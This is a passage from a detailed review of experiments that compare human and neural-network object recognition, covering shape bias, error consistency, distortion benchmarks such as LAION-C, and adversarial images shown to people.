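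Buckner proposes classifying non-robust features and finding out which architectures and training choices produce each kind. Engineers have done this with the faint checkerboards in pictures from early image generators, tracing the pattern to one step of the computation, which allowed them to reduce it. For features whose origin is unknown, Buckner recommends studying the same question with several methods and trusting an answer more if all of them support it.

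By that standard, the evidence is mixed. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, the features transfer between architectures, so they are not quirks of one design. In Li's experiments, they largely fail to transfer between training methods, which suggests that they are an artefact of learning from labels. This does not prove it, because a network that learns to fill in hidden patches may ignore a faint pattern that is really there if it helps little with that task.

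Artefacts of the camera or the image file need another test. If most aeroplane pictures in a collection came from a website that sharpens its images, traces of the sharpening would predict "aeroplane" in test pictures from the same collection, and switching architectures or training methods would not expose them. Blurring or compressing the pictures, as Mouton and colleagues did, cannot distinguish such artefacts from real properties of the objects, because it destroys faint signs of both. New photographs of the same kinds of object, taken with other equipment and of equal quality, would be more informative, because features of the objects should still predict the class while traces of the old equipment should not. Mouton and colleagues list a test on independently collected images among those they have yet to run.

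## Experiments on human vision

The argument that networks differ deeply from people depends on the assumption that people rely on stable features. This is easy to take for granted because naming a familiar object feels effortless, even in a bad photograph. Vision scientists cannot directly inspect the features a person uses, so they infer them from behaviour.

### Inferring a feature from mistakes

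In this method, called psychophysics, researchers change one property of a picture, keep the rest as constant as possible, and measure how often people still name the object. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* gives the example of a hammer, which the head alone would bring to mind but a vague wooden handle hardly would. If an experiment confirmed this, the head would count as a diagnostic feature.

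When an experiment removes a property from pictures, a drop in recognition is more informative than no drop. If people fail, they needed the property in those pictures, but if they still succeed, they may have switched to another cue. Someone who can recognise a zebra by its stripes or by its outline will pass a test without stripes, even if they normally use the stripes.

To show that a feature is stable, an experiment must also keep the feature and change something irrelevant. Bart and Hegdé (2012), in *Invariant object recognition based on extended fragments*, did this with computer-generated objects called digital embryos, which were new to the participants. They trained people to recognise individual embryos under different lighting, always showing the whole object. The participants could then recognise embryos across lighting changes from fragments alone, provided the fragments contained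 the relevant information. People can therefore use features of this kind, although the experiment does not show how much they use them to recognise dogs and cars.

### The band of detail people use

If people recognise a picture using only some of the stripe patterns that make it up, random noise should interfere mainly when its stripes are about as wide as the ones they use. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to compare people with networks.

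The researchers took ImageNet photographs from 16 familiar categories, made them grey and reduced their contrast to 20%. They then added noise from one of seven bands, each an octave wide, so its finest stripes are half as wide as its broadest. The centres of the bands ran from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark one. Fourteen people classified the pictures with unlimited viewing time. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the results and took its width at half height as the observer's bandwidth.

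The human bandwidth was 1.00 octave, close to earlier measurements for letters (about 1.6) and plain stripes (1 to 2). The 76 networks had bandwidths from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as "2-4 times" the human width, but the widest network bandwidth they report is about six times the human one. A bandwidth of one octave covers a twofold range of stripe widths, while 5.98 octaves covers a range of about 63-fold.

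The human band only partly supports Buckner's suggestion that people may miss non-robust features because their eyes are not sharp enough. It typically lies around 28 to 56 cycles per image, or stripes two to four pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide, so people use fairly fine detail. The networks' bands extend beyond the human one in both directions, so broad patterns that barely affect people can also disturb a network.

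The direction of the difference is more certain than the exact ratio, because the measured width also depends on an observer's overall sensitivity to noise. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.16, and any band in which an observer stayed above 50% accuracy at that level counted as zero. Suppose one observer falls to 50% accuracy at 0.08 in the most sensitive band and would need 0.32 in the neighbouring bands. Only one band registers, and the curve is narrow. An observer four times as sensitive in every band falls to 50% at 0.02 and 0.08, so three bands register and the curve is about two octaves wide, even though both observers have the same relative sensitivity across bands. This effect may account for part of the networks' extra width. Subramanian and colleagues also note that removing frequencies from the picture, instead of masking them with noise, gives different results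 in people.

Adversarial training did not make the networks' bands more human. Among versions of one network trained with increasing budgets, the more robust ones tended to have wider bands, and one of these versions had the widest band of all 76 networks. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. Their adversarially trained networks show the opposite relation, and only an experiment that narrows the band directly could test the suggestion.

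### Outlines and the arrangement of parts

The noise experiment shows the scale of the detail people use but not how they put it together, since a dog and a jumble of its parts contain much the same stripes. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of arrangement in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They used six black silhouettes, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, that the standard network VGG-19 recognised. In one test they rearranged the parts of each object but preserved most of the local curves. In another they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Ten people took each test and wrote down what they saw.

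| Silhouettes | People, one second | People, unlimited time | VGG-19, correct name among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Sawtooth edge | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

(The running text of the paper gives 23% for the first figure, but the results for the six objects average 28%, which agrees with the abstract.)

The sawtooth result is good evidence that people can recognise objects without the fine detail of their outlines. The result for rearranged parts is harder to interpret. VGG-19 had five guesses where a person had one, and the test used objects that the network could already recognise. People may also have seen the parts but refused to name the whole. One participant reasonably described the rearranged violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar".

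Sensitivity to overall shape is compatible with a preference for stripes a few pixels wide, because the two findings concern different kinds of frequency. An outline can be described as a sum of waves running around the object. Slow waves set its proportions, and fast waves add small bumps. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, an experiment with animal silhouettes, starts from the finding that people are much more sensitive than networks to the slow waves. A sawtooth edge adds fast waves and leaves the slow ones almost unchanged. People may therefore use fine detail in the picture to locate an edge, and then rely on the edge's overall course.

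"Overall shape" also involves more than one measurement. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* predicted how alike shapes look to people by combining many different descriptions of each shape. The features people use to recognise objects may also vary from person to person, as *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* argues.

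Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, also studied the arrangement of parts, using animal silhouettes. They cut each one along its horizontal midline, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing* reports that these "Frankensteins" confused people but not networks. Changes meant to make networks more like the brain did not help, according to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), and no network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial.

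In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out that flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Their own test uses pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square patches. The patches might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An observer scores only by naming both pictures correctly, which happens by chance about once in 81 attempts. Local texture is not enough to name both, because the patches are identical.

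People did well on this test, and the best of 86 networks came close to them, so the early failures of VGG-19 do not extend to all neural networks. Of two networks with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on class labels recognised both pictures in 23.61% of the pairs, and one trained to match pictures with text did so in 77.78%. A network that can see only small regions at a time scored near chance, so the joins between patches do not reveal the answer. Adversarial training again made little difference, which suggests that stability under small changes to an image and sensitivity to the arrangement of parts are separate properties.

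### Young children and distorted pictures

People might recognise distorted pictures simply because they have seen so many. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this explanation on children aged 4 to 15. Each child saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then pointed to one of 16 icons. In one experiment, the researchers turned up to 35% of the pixels black or white. In another, they smeared the picture.

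Children aged 4 to 6 named fewer objects than adults even in undistorted pictures. Much of the difference came from particular categories. The children recognised 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on cars and aeroplanes. To measure robustness separately, Huber and colleagues divided each group's accuracy on distorted pictures by its accuracy on undistorted ones. By this measure, the youngest children were about as robust as adults to the black and white pixels and nearly as robust to the smearing. Only three adults took part in each experiment, so small differences between the age groups could have gone unnoticed.

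The team then estimated how many images the children had seen. A five-year-old has been awake for roughly 80 million seconds. At about 2.6 fixations per second, the rate the team used for this age group, that is about 200 million fixations, although many are of nearly the same scene. By the higher estimates, the youngest children had seen about as many images as two networks trained on ImageNet had processed, but the networks were 15 to 30% less robust. A network called SWAG was about as robust as children aged 13 to 15, but it was trained on 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. Those children had seen only about 779 million, even if every fixation counts as a new image.

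Whether children need less visual data than networks depends on what counts as an image. A network called BiT-M, trained on 14 million different photographs, was about as robust as a child of six or seven. If a child that age has seen a new image only every eight seconds, the total is around 13 million, about as many as the network. Children also see objects move, walk round them and touch them, while networks are usually trained on unrelated photographs.

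Human robustness clearly does not need billions of photographs. But the results do not show that it is innate, because a four-year-old already has years of visual experience and the method was unsuitable for younger children.

### Where recognition changes abruptly

In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues looked for the smallest piece of a picture that people can still recognise. As *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes, they cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution, step by step, until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. The "recognition gap" is the fall in accuracy at the last step. If 90% of people recognise one patch and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the gap is 0.7.

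The average gap in accuracy was 0.71. The procedure did not guarantee such a large gap, because accuracy could have fallen past 50% gradually, for example from 51% to 49%. A slight crop or loss of resolution can therefore stop most people from naming what they see, so human recognition does not always change smoothly as an image changes.

On the same patches, the computer vision algorithms of the time had an average gap of only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the algorithms lack. But they chose the patches at the point where people start to fail, and there is no reason to expect a program's accuracy to drop sharply at the same point. A follow-up study used a machine instead of people to search for such patches, and found what it called "fragile recognition images". The evidence for the large human gap is solid, but the evidence for a difference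 between people and machines is much weaker.

Ullman's team found these abrupt changes only after removing most of a photograph, whereas an attacker can find adversarial examples for a network very close to almost any complete photograph. The patches are therefore evidence that human recognition does not always change smoothly, but not that it is unstable around ordinary photographs.

### Stable but wrong

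A perception can be stable without being accurate. The Kanizsa triangle is three black discs, each missing a wedge, arranged so that the gaps suggest the corners of a triangle. Most people see a white triangle that seems brighter than the paper, with edges running across places where nothing is printed. They usually still see it after small changes to the discs, and knowing how the illusion works does not make it disappear. To agree with people here, a network would have to report an edge that is not in the image.

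A viewer can see the duck-rabbit drawing as either a duck or a rabbit, and can switch between the two while the picture stays the same. Local stability is defined for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, so that definition does not apply to such a viewer. For people, it has to be defined by probabilities, so that a small change to the picture causes only a small change in how often they say "duck".

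Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that illusions and ambiguous figures are not adversarial examples. These pictures depend on very particular arrangements, while an attacker can turn an arbitrary photograph into an adversarial example. They are right about the definition, so these pictures are no evidence that people share the networks' weakness. The pictures do show that human answers are a poor standard for what is in an image.

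### A glance and a long look

"Human recognition" covers at least two processes. One, which vision scientists call core object recognition, is naming an object quickly from a single glance. Wichmann and Geirhos describe experiments that isolate this process by showing a picture for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for a useful eye movement, then covering it with strong noise to limit further processing in the brain. Participants must also answer quickly, which leaves little time for reasoning. These conditions allow the fairest comparison with a network that processes each picture in one pass.

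With more time, people move their eyes to collect several views, notice contradictions and work out what an odd picture shows. Their success may therefore depend more on checking and inference than on the features available at first glance.

The experiments mix brief and unlimited viewing. Huber's 300 milliseconds with a noise mask come close to a single glance. Subramanian's participants had unlimited time, so their narrow band describes what people can use when they look as long as they like. Even Baker's one-second condition allows an adult about three fixations. Without the time limit, correct answers for the rearranged silhouettes rose from 17 of 60 to 22 of 60. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for the violin but fell from 10% to zero for the hammer. The same people had already seen these silhouettes in the one-second test, so practice may explain the overall improvement as well as extra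 time does. Viewing time matters even more when researchers show people adversarial images designed for networks, because a weak effect at first glance may disappear when people look longer.

### The premise that survives

The evidence supports a narrower premise than the argument began with. People rely heavily on outlines and the arrangement of parts to recognise familiar objects, and these cues remain informative under many visible changes. Children largely have this kind of robustness by age five. Some networks now come close to human scores on rearranged patches, so it does not distinguish people from every network.

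These experiments don't show whether people are also stable against the *worst* small change, because the experimenters chose their distortions in advance or at random. Random noise is a weak test because it rarely comes close to the worst change of the same size. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people should still resist tiny attacks, because tiny changes cannot move an object's boundaries. That is plausible, but it holds only if people prioritise shape even when an attacker has pushed every other cue towards the wrong answer, which none of these experiments tested.

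## People and models on the same unfamiliar images

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion, that people and networks generalise differently away from ordinary images, by showing both the same unusual pictures. They can then compare accuracy (how often each names the object correctly) and errors (which pictures each gets wrong and what it calls them instead). A network can be as accurate as people and still make quite different mistakes.

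### One test for both

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that Robert Geirhos, Felix Wichmann and others began at the University of Tübingen in 2017. A participant sits in a dark room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen. Each picture appears briefly before a burst of visual noise, as in the tests of children by Huber and colleagues. The participant then picks one of 16 icons, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

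The network receives the same picture. It normally chooses among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the researchers assign those classes to the 16 categories. For example, "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

Each experiment uses few people, who each complete many trials. This measures each person precisely but gives little information about how much people differ.

### Practice with one distortion

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found that people handled low contrast, added noise and smearing better than networks did. People and networks also made less similar mistakes as the images became harder to make out. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of distortion and about 83,000 human trials. People outperformed three standard networks on nearly all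 the distortions. Wichmann and Geirhos report that at one level of random noise, people still named 50 to 60% of the objects correctly while all three networks were guessing.

The 2018 experiments also included networks trained on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion consistently beat people on it but did very poorly on others. Another network was trained on low contrast, blur, rotation and several other changes, including noise that turns scattered pixels black or white. It still failed on noise that shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though both kinds of noise look like static to most people.

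A network that classifies distorted pictures accurately may therefore rely on features that survive the distortion, or it may have been trained on that distortion. This ambiguity affects every later comparison in which networks catch up with people.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked which cues people and networks use to recognise objects. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but this could be because such pictures look unlike anything in their training set, not because networks ignore shape. The team therefore made pictures with conflicting cues, using an algorithm called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified this picture as an Indian elephant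 with 63.9% confidence.

The team made 1,280 such pictures from objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly on their own. They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. They then calculated shape bias from the answers that matched either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks had 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

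To test whether this was a limit of the architecture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the overall shape but makes the local texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on its training data.

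Results from a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels help to explain why ordinary training favours texture. The correct class was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. Small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so a network can do well on them without learning much about how the whole object is arranged.

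The network trained on repainted pictures did better than the ordinary one on every distortion the team tested except blur, although its training included none of these distortions. The team attributed the improvement to the network's use of shape, but repainting also makes the training pictures more varied, which could help by itself.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) later found that a high shape bias is not enough to make a network robust. They tested five versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. More adversarial training always increased the shape bias, but it also made the network more vulnerable to random distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

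### Did scale raise shape bias?

In 2023, researchers at Google reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, compared with about 96% for people. (A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others.) One interpretation is that networks use shape as people do once they are large enough.

The earlier results show that a network does not need to be large to have a high shape bias. Training ResNet-50 on repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81% without adding parameters, and adversarial training also raised shape bias. Wichmann and Geirhos cite work that identifies data augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures, as an important factor. The Google model differed from earlier networks in its design and training data as well as its size, so any of these could have caused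 the rise in its score. Scale may still contribute, but measuring its effect would require networks that differ only in size.

The shape bias score also leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gives the shape answer for 30 pictures, the texture answer for 10 and an unrelated answer for 960 has a shape bias of 75%, although it recognises hardly anything. In the original experiment, many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

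The "texture" can also contain shapes. Some of the original textures consist of many copies of an object, such as rows of bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised small bottle outlines. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples of pictures whose texture cue contains such outlines.

A third problem is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. When Doshi and colleagues removed the background texture, ordinary networks' shape bias rose about as much as stylised training raises it on the standard test. Much of the measured preference for texture may therefore depend on how much of the picture the texture covers. People saw the same textured backgrounds and still answered by shape, so the difference between people and ordinary networks is real. But a rise in a network's score is weak evidence that it represents shape as people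 do.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers with high accuracy will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which corrects for this. Suppose that two observers have accuracies a and b and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on a share ab of the pictures and both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b), so the agreement expected by chance is

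$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

If the observed agreement is p_o, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Two observers who are each 80% correct would agree by chance on 68% of pictures, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 75%, their error consistency is (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.22. It would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agreed exactly as often as expected by chance. Two observers who are each 95% correct agree on 90% of pictures even if they never fail on the same one. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so their error consistency would be about −0.05.

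Error consistency depends partly on accuracy. If one observer is 95% correct and the other 80%, they must disagree on at least 15% of the pictures. Their error consistency then cannot exceed 0.35, even if the weaker observer also fails on every picture that the stronger one gets wrong. A network that becomes more accurate than people can score lower for that reason alone.

Mixing easy and hard pictures has the opposite effect. Suppose half the pictures are so clear that two observers name all of them correctly, and the other half are so distorted that each observer names only 10% correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Within each half, the observers agree no more than chance predicts, but over all the pictures their error consistency is 0.82. The 2021 comparison avoided this problem by calculating error consistency separately for each level of distortion and then averaging the results.

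### Seventeen sets of pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of pictures and collected 85,120 human trials. Five sets contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, repainted photographs and pictures with conflicting cues. The other twelve contained pictures altered by changes such as noise or blur, most of them at several strengths. The 2018 study had shown different pictures to different people, which made it impossible to compare individual mistakes, so the team collected new data by showing several people the same pictures.

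The difference in accuracy between people and models had nearly disappeared. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million pictures, was more accurate than people on average over the 17 sets. The size of the training set had the largest effect, larger than that of advanced architectures. Learning without labels made little difference in itself. Three label-free networks did unusually well on noise and low contrast, but ordinary networks did just as well when the team trained them on pictures altered in the same way. Wichmann and Geirhos note that none of the 52 networks came close to people on blurred pictures.

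The networks still made different mistakes from people. Even for the best networks, error consistency with people was only about half that between two people. The same pictures were hard for most networks, even when their training methods were very different. Training on more data brought the networks' mistakes closer to people's in many of the image sets, but not all.

Agreement between people is the right standard for judging models, because people sometimes click the wrong icon or blink at the wrong moment, and no model can predict such slips. By that standard, the 2021 results support the stronger reading of "generalise differently", that networks get different pictures wrong than people do, not just more of them.

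### Has training on the web made the test familiar?

ImageNet contains mostly clean photographs, so blur and noise were new to a network trained on it. The web has many blurred, grainy and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They easily found pictures with distortions like those in ImageNet-C, a widely used robustness test. A network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar pictures, just as the networks of 2018 did well on distortions they had been trained on.

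Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
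- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- **Stickers** covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. Nineteen students took part, and each saw 600 pictures with two of the distortions. They chose from 16 categories and earned a bonus for high scores. They could look at each picture for 2.5 seconds, long enough for several eye movements, so the test measures more than recognition at a glance.

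The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L are vision transformers whose training included filling in hidden parts of pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that accept text and pictures. Since no participant saw all six distortions, the row for the best person combines results from different people.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
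|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
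| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

The best models now match or exceed people on average, but most of their lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, which break up the picture's contours or textures, EVA02-L averages 63.3% and the best people average 64.0%. ResNet-50, the kind of network most early studies tested, remains far less accurate than people on every distortion.

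Familiarity cannot fully explain the models' progress, since they did well on distortions they had probably never seen. But a new distortion can still resemble ones a model has seen. For example, Li and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in hidden patches may help a model with pictures partly covered by shapes or stickers. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest strength and 92% at the strongest. The team thinks that some models then identify the object from the background that remains visible. If so, those models beat people by using a cue that carries little information about the object itself.

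Training a vision transformer on pictures with the six distortions raised its accuracy on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. The distorted pictures therefore contained information useful for recognition, but neither people nor models without this training could use most of it.

Li and colleagues also had evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. Models perform worse on it, and its images are further from those in LAION by a standard statistical measure (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). Worse performance is weak evidence of novelty, since a distortion can also cause it by hiding more of the picture. The statistical distance is more direct evidence, but it depends on which features the measuring network has learned.

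The models' mistakes did not become more like people's as their accuracy rose. Error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, and from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the plot's caption. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed by "super-human strategies". This is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. Only one person viewed each picture, so we don't know how consistent two people would have been with each other. The gap in accuracy between models and people also limits how high error consistency can be. On the checkerboard pictures, EVA-G is right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%, so their error consistency, pooled across all strengths, could not exceed about 0.06. The limit for the whole test is about 0.60.

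### Comparing mistakes at matched difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that the strengths of different distortions are not comparable. The third level of blur may be trivial for people and the third level of noise nearly impossible. They therefore ordered the conditions of the 2021 experiments by how hard people found them. They converted each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and measured how far the average for a distorted condition lay from the average for undistorted pictures, in units of the standard deviation among the undistorted results:

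$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

Suppose people correctly name 90% of undistorted pictures, which is 2.2 in log odds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A condition in which they name 50% has log odds of 0, which is about 7.3 standard deviations lower, so its score is about −7.3. A statistical procedure sorted the scores into four groups, from nearly undistorted to so distorted that people were guessing. The team left the last group out of the comparison with models because the mistakes people make when guessing have no meaningful pattern.

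Xu and colleagues added a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both get a picture wrong, again corrected for chance. With mild distortions, people often failed on the same pictures and gave the same wrong answers, as if the distortion made the picture look like a particular alternative. Several models came close to people on this measure. With severe distortions, people's answers varied more. On very low-contrast pictures, people agreed strongly about which ones they could not recognise but hardly at all about what to call them.

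The team compared 31 models with people, dividing each model's agreement with people by how much people agreed with each other. Models trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP, were the most human-like overall. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers under mild distortion but less so under severe distortion. No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other.

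Differences in accuracy may explain part of the reversal. Vision transformers are often more accurate than convolutional networks, which can lower their maximum possible consistency with people under mild distortion. Under severe distortion, convolutional networks often fail on pictures that people can still name, which lowers the networks' maximum instead. Matching the difficulty for people does not make the models equally accurate. The human baseline also has only four participants per condition, and most of the models are several years old.

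### Which object people and networks mistake for which

Mistakes also have a direction, since an observer may often call cats dogs but rarely call dogs cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured this asymmetry in the human and network data from 2018. The sixteen categories form 120 pairs. If an observer calls 6% of cats dogs and 2% of dogs cats, that pair has an asymmetry of 0.04. "Breadth" is the share of pairs with any asymmetry, and "strength" is the average asymmetry among those pairs.

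People had weak one-way confusions between many pairs of objects (breadth 0.712, strength 0.042), while networks had stronger ones between fewer pairs (breadth 0.535, strength 0.141). The networks' most common wrong answer also accounted for more of their errors, and it changed more from one distortion to another than people's did.

Some networks trained on distorted pictures had confusions no stronger than those of humans, but the breadth stayed low, with confusions between only a few pairs. This is a third pattern, different from the human one.

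Caglar and colleagues then tested 15 more modern systems, but the gap remained. Six of them, including CLIP, rank among the most human-like on error consistency, but their breadth was 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people in the same data. A network can therefore become more like people in which pictures it gets wrong and still give those pictures different labels than people do.

The breadth result should be read with caution because the measure counts any asymmetry, however small. If people sometimes click a random wrong icon, small chance differences will appear in many pairs, raising breadth and lowering average strength. Breadth was lower for individual people than for the group, which the team attributed to the smaller number of trials. But random clicks cannot easily explain why the networks' total asymmetry was larger. Averaged over all 120 pairs, it was roughly 0.075 for networks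 and 0.030 for people.

Tests of multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, fit this distinction, although they do not involve naming distorted objects. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people and models often missed the same questions but rarely gave the same wrong answer. People were about equally accurate for every type of object, while the models' accuracy varied widely. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify a distortion and its strength. People's and models' mistakes were more alike on this test, and both did worse on strength than on type. People identified the type of distortion 83.6% of the time and its strength 69.9% of the time. Neither result shows how models recognise objects, but the second shows that errors can be similar simply because one part of a task is harder for everyone.

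### Are networks models of human vision?

Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed the evidence up to 2023 and called networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They distinguish a scientific tool, which is useful for what it does, from a model, which is a concrete version of a theory. Networks are excellent tools, but to be an adequate model of human behaviour, a network would also have to predict which pictures people get wrong and help explain why.

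In experiments, several networks that classified 70 to 80% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly fell below 20% on objects seen from slightly unusual angles, and even the best network scored below 50%. People recognise these objects easily, at least in the published examples. However, the experimenters had searched for angles that make networks fail, and nobody had run an equivalent search for angles that make people fail.

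They also propose a thought experiment with two sets of pictures. The first would contain adversarial pictures and odd viewpoints that people name easily while networks score 0%. The second would contain distorted pictures on which networks do well and people do badly. They argue that it would be impossible to assemble both sets if people and networks recognised objects in similar ways. The first set is strong evidence, because an attack can make a network fail on almost any picture. The second is weaker if its pictures were chosen because of past failures. Any two people also fail on partly different pictures, so a set could be chosen to make one do badly and the other well. To be convincing, the difference would have to persist when new people and networks saw the same pictures.

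Wichmann and Geirhos stressed that their verdict applied to the networks of the time, and they expected later ones to improve. Accuracy has since improved, and the LAION-C results make it hard to argue that networks in general are less robust than people to unfamiliar distortions. The studies by Xu and Caglar support the other half of the verdict, because the models they tested still make different mistakes from people. Most of those models are older than the best ones on LAION-C, so the studies don't establish whether the most accurate recent systems make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

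Even if models agreed more closely with people, researchers would still need to explain human vision. A network that predicted every human mistake would be very useful for designing experiments, but with millions of parameters it might be nearly as hard to understand as the visual system it was meant to explain. Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that this may be unavoidable, because a simple model may not be able to predict behaviour as complex as object recognition.

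## Attacks on networks shown to people

An attacker can compute which small change to a picture will most mislead a network, but cannot compute this for a person. Researchers have therefore attacked networks and shown the altered pictures to people. The distortions in the comparisons above were not tailored to individual pictures in this way.

There is a theoretical reason to expect these attacks to have some effect on people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, point out that Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise applies to any classifier, human or machine. Ford and colleagues' theorem assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer for a given picture, but people's answers vary, so the theorem is only suggestive here. It also does not imply that people and networks fail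 on the same pictures.

Discussions of these experiments often merge three different results: people can guess what a network called a picture, an attack on a network can make people slightly more likely to choose one answer over another, and an attack can make people see a different object. Someone may correctly guess that a network labelled a pattern a bagel without seeing a bagel in it themselves, so good guessing is not evidence that people see what networks report.

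### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants that a machine had named some pictures and asked them to work out, with no time limit, which names it had given. In the first three experiments, the pictures were 48 of the unrecognisable patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. In the simplest test, participants saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. A separate group saw all 48 labels and answered the question "What is this?" instead of guessing what a machine had said.

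Later experiments used pictures that looked like static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was high throughout. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate the average share of pictures on which a participant and the network agreed.

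| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
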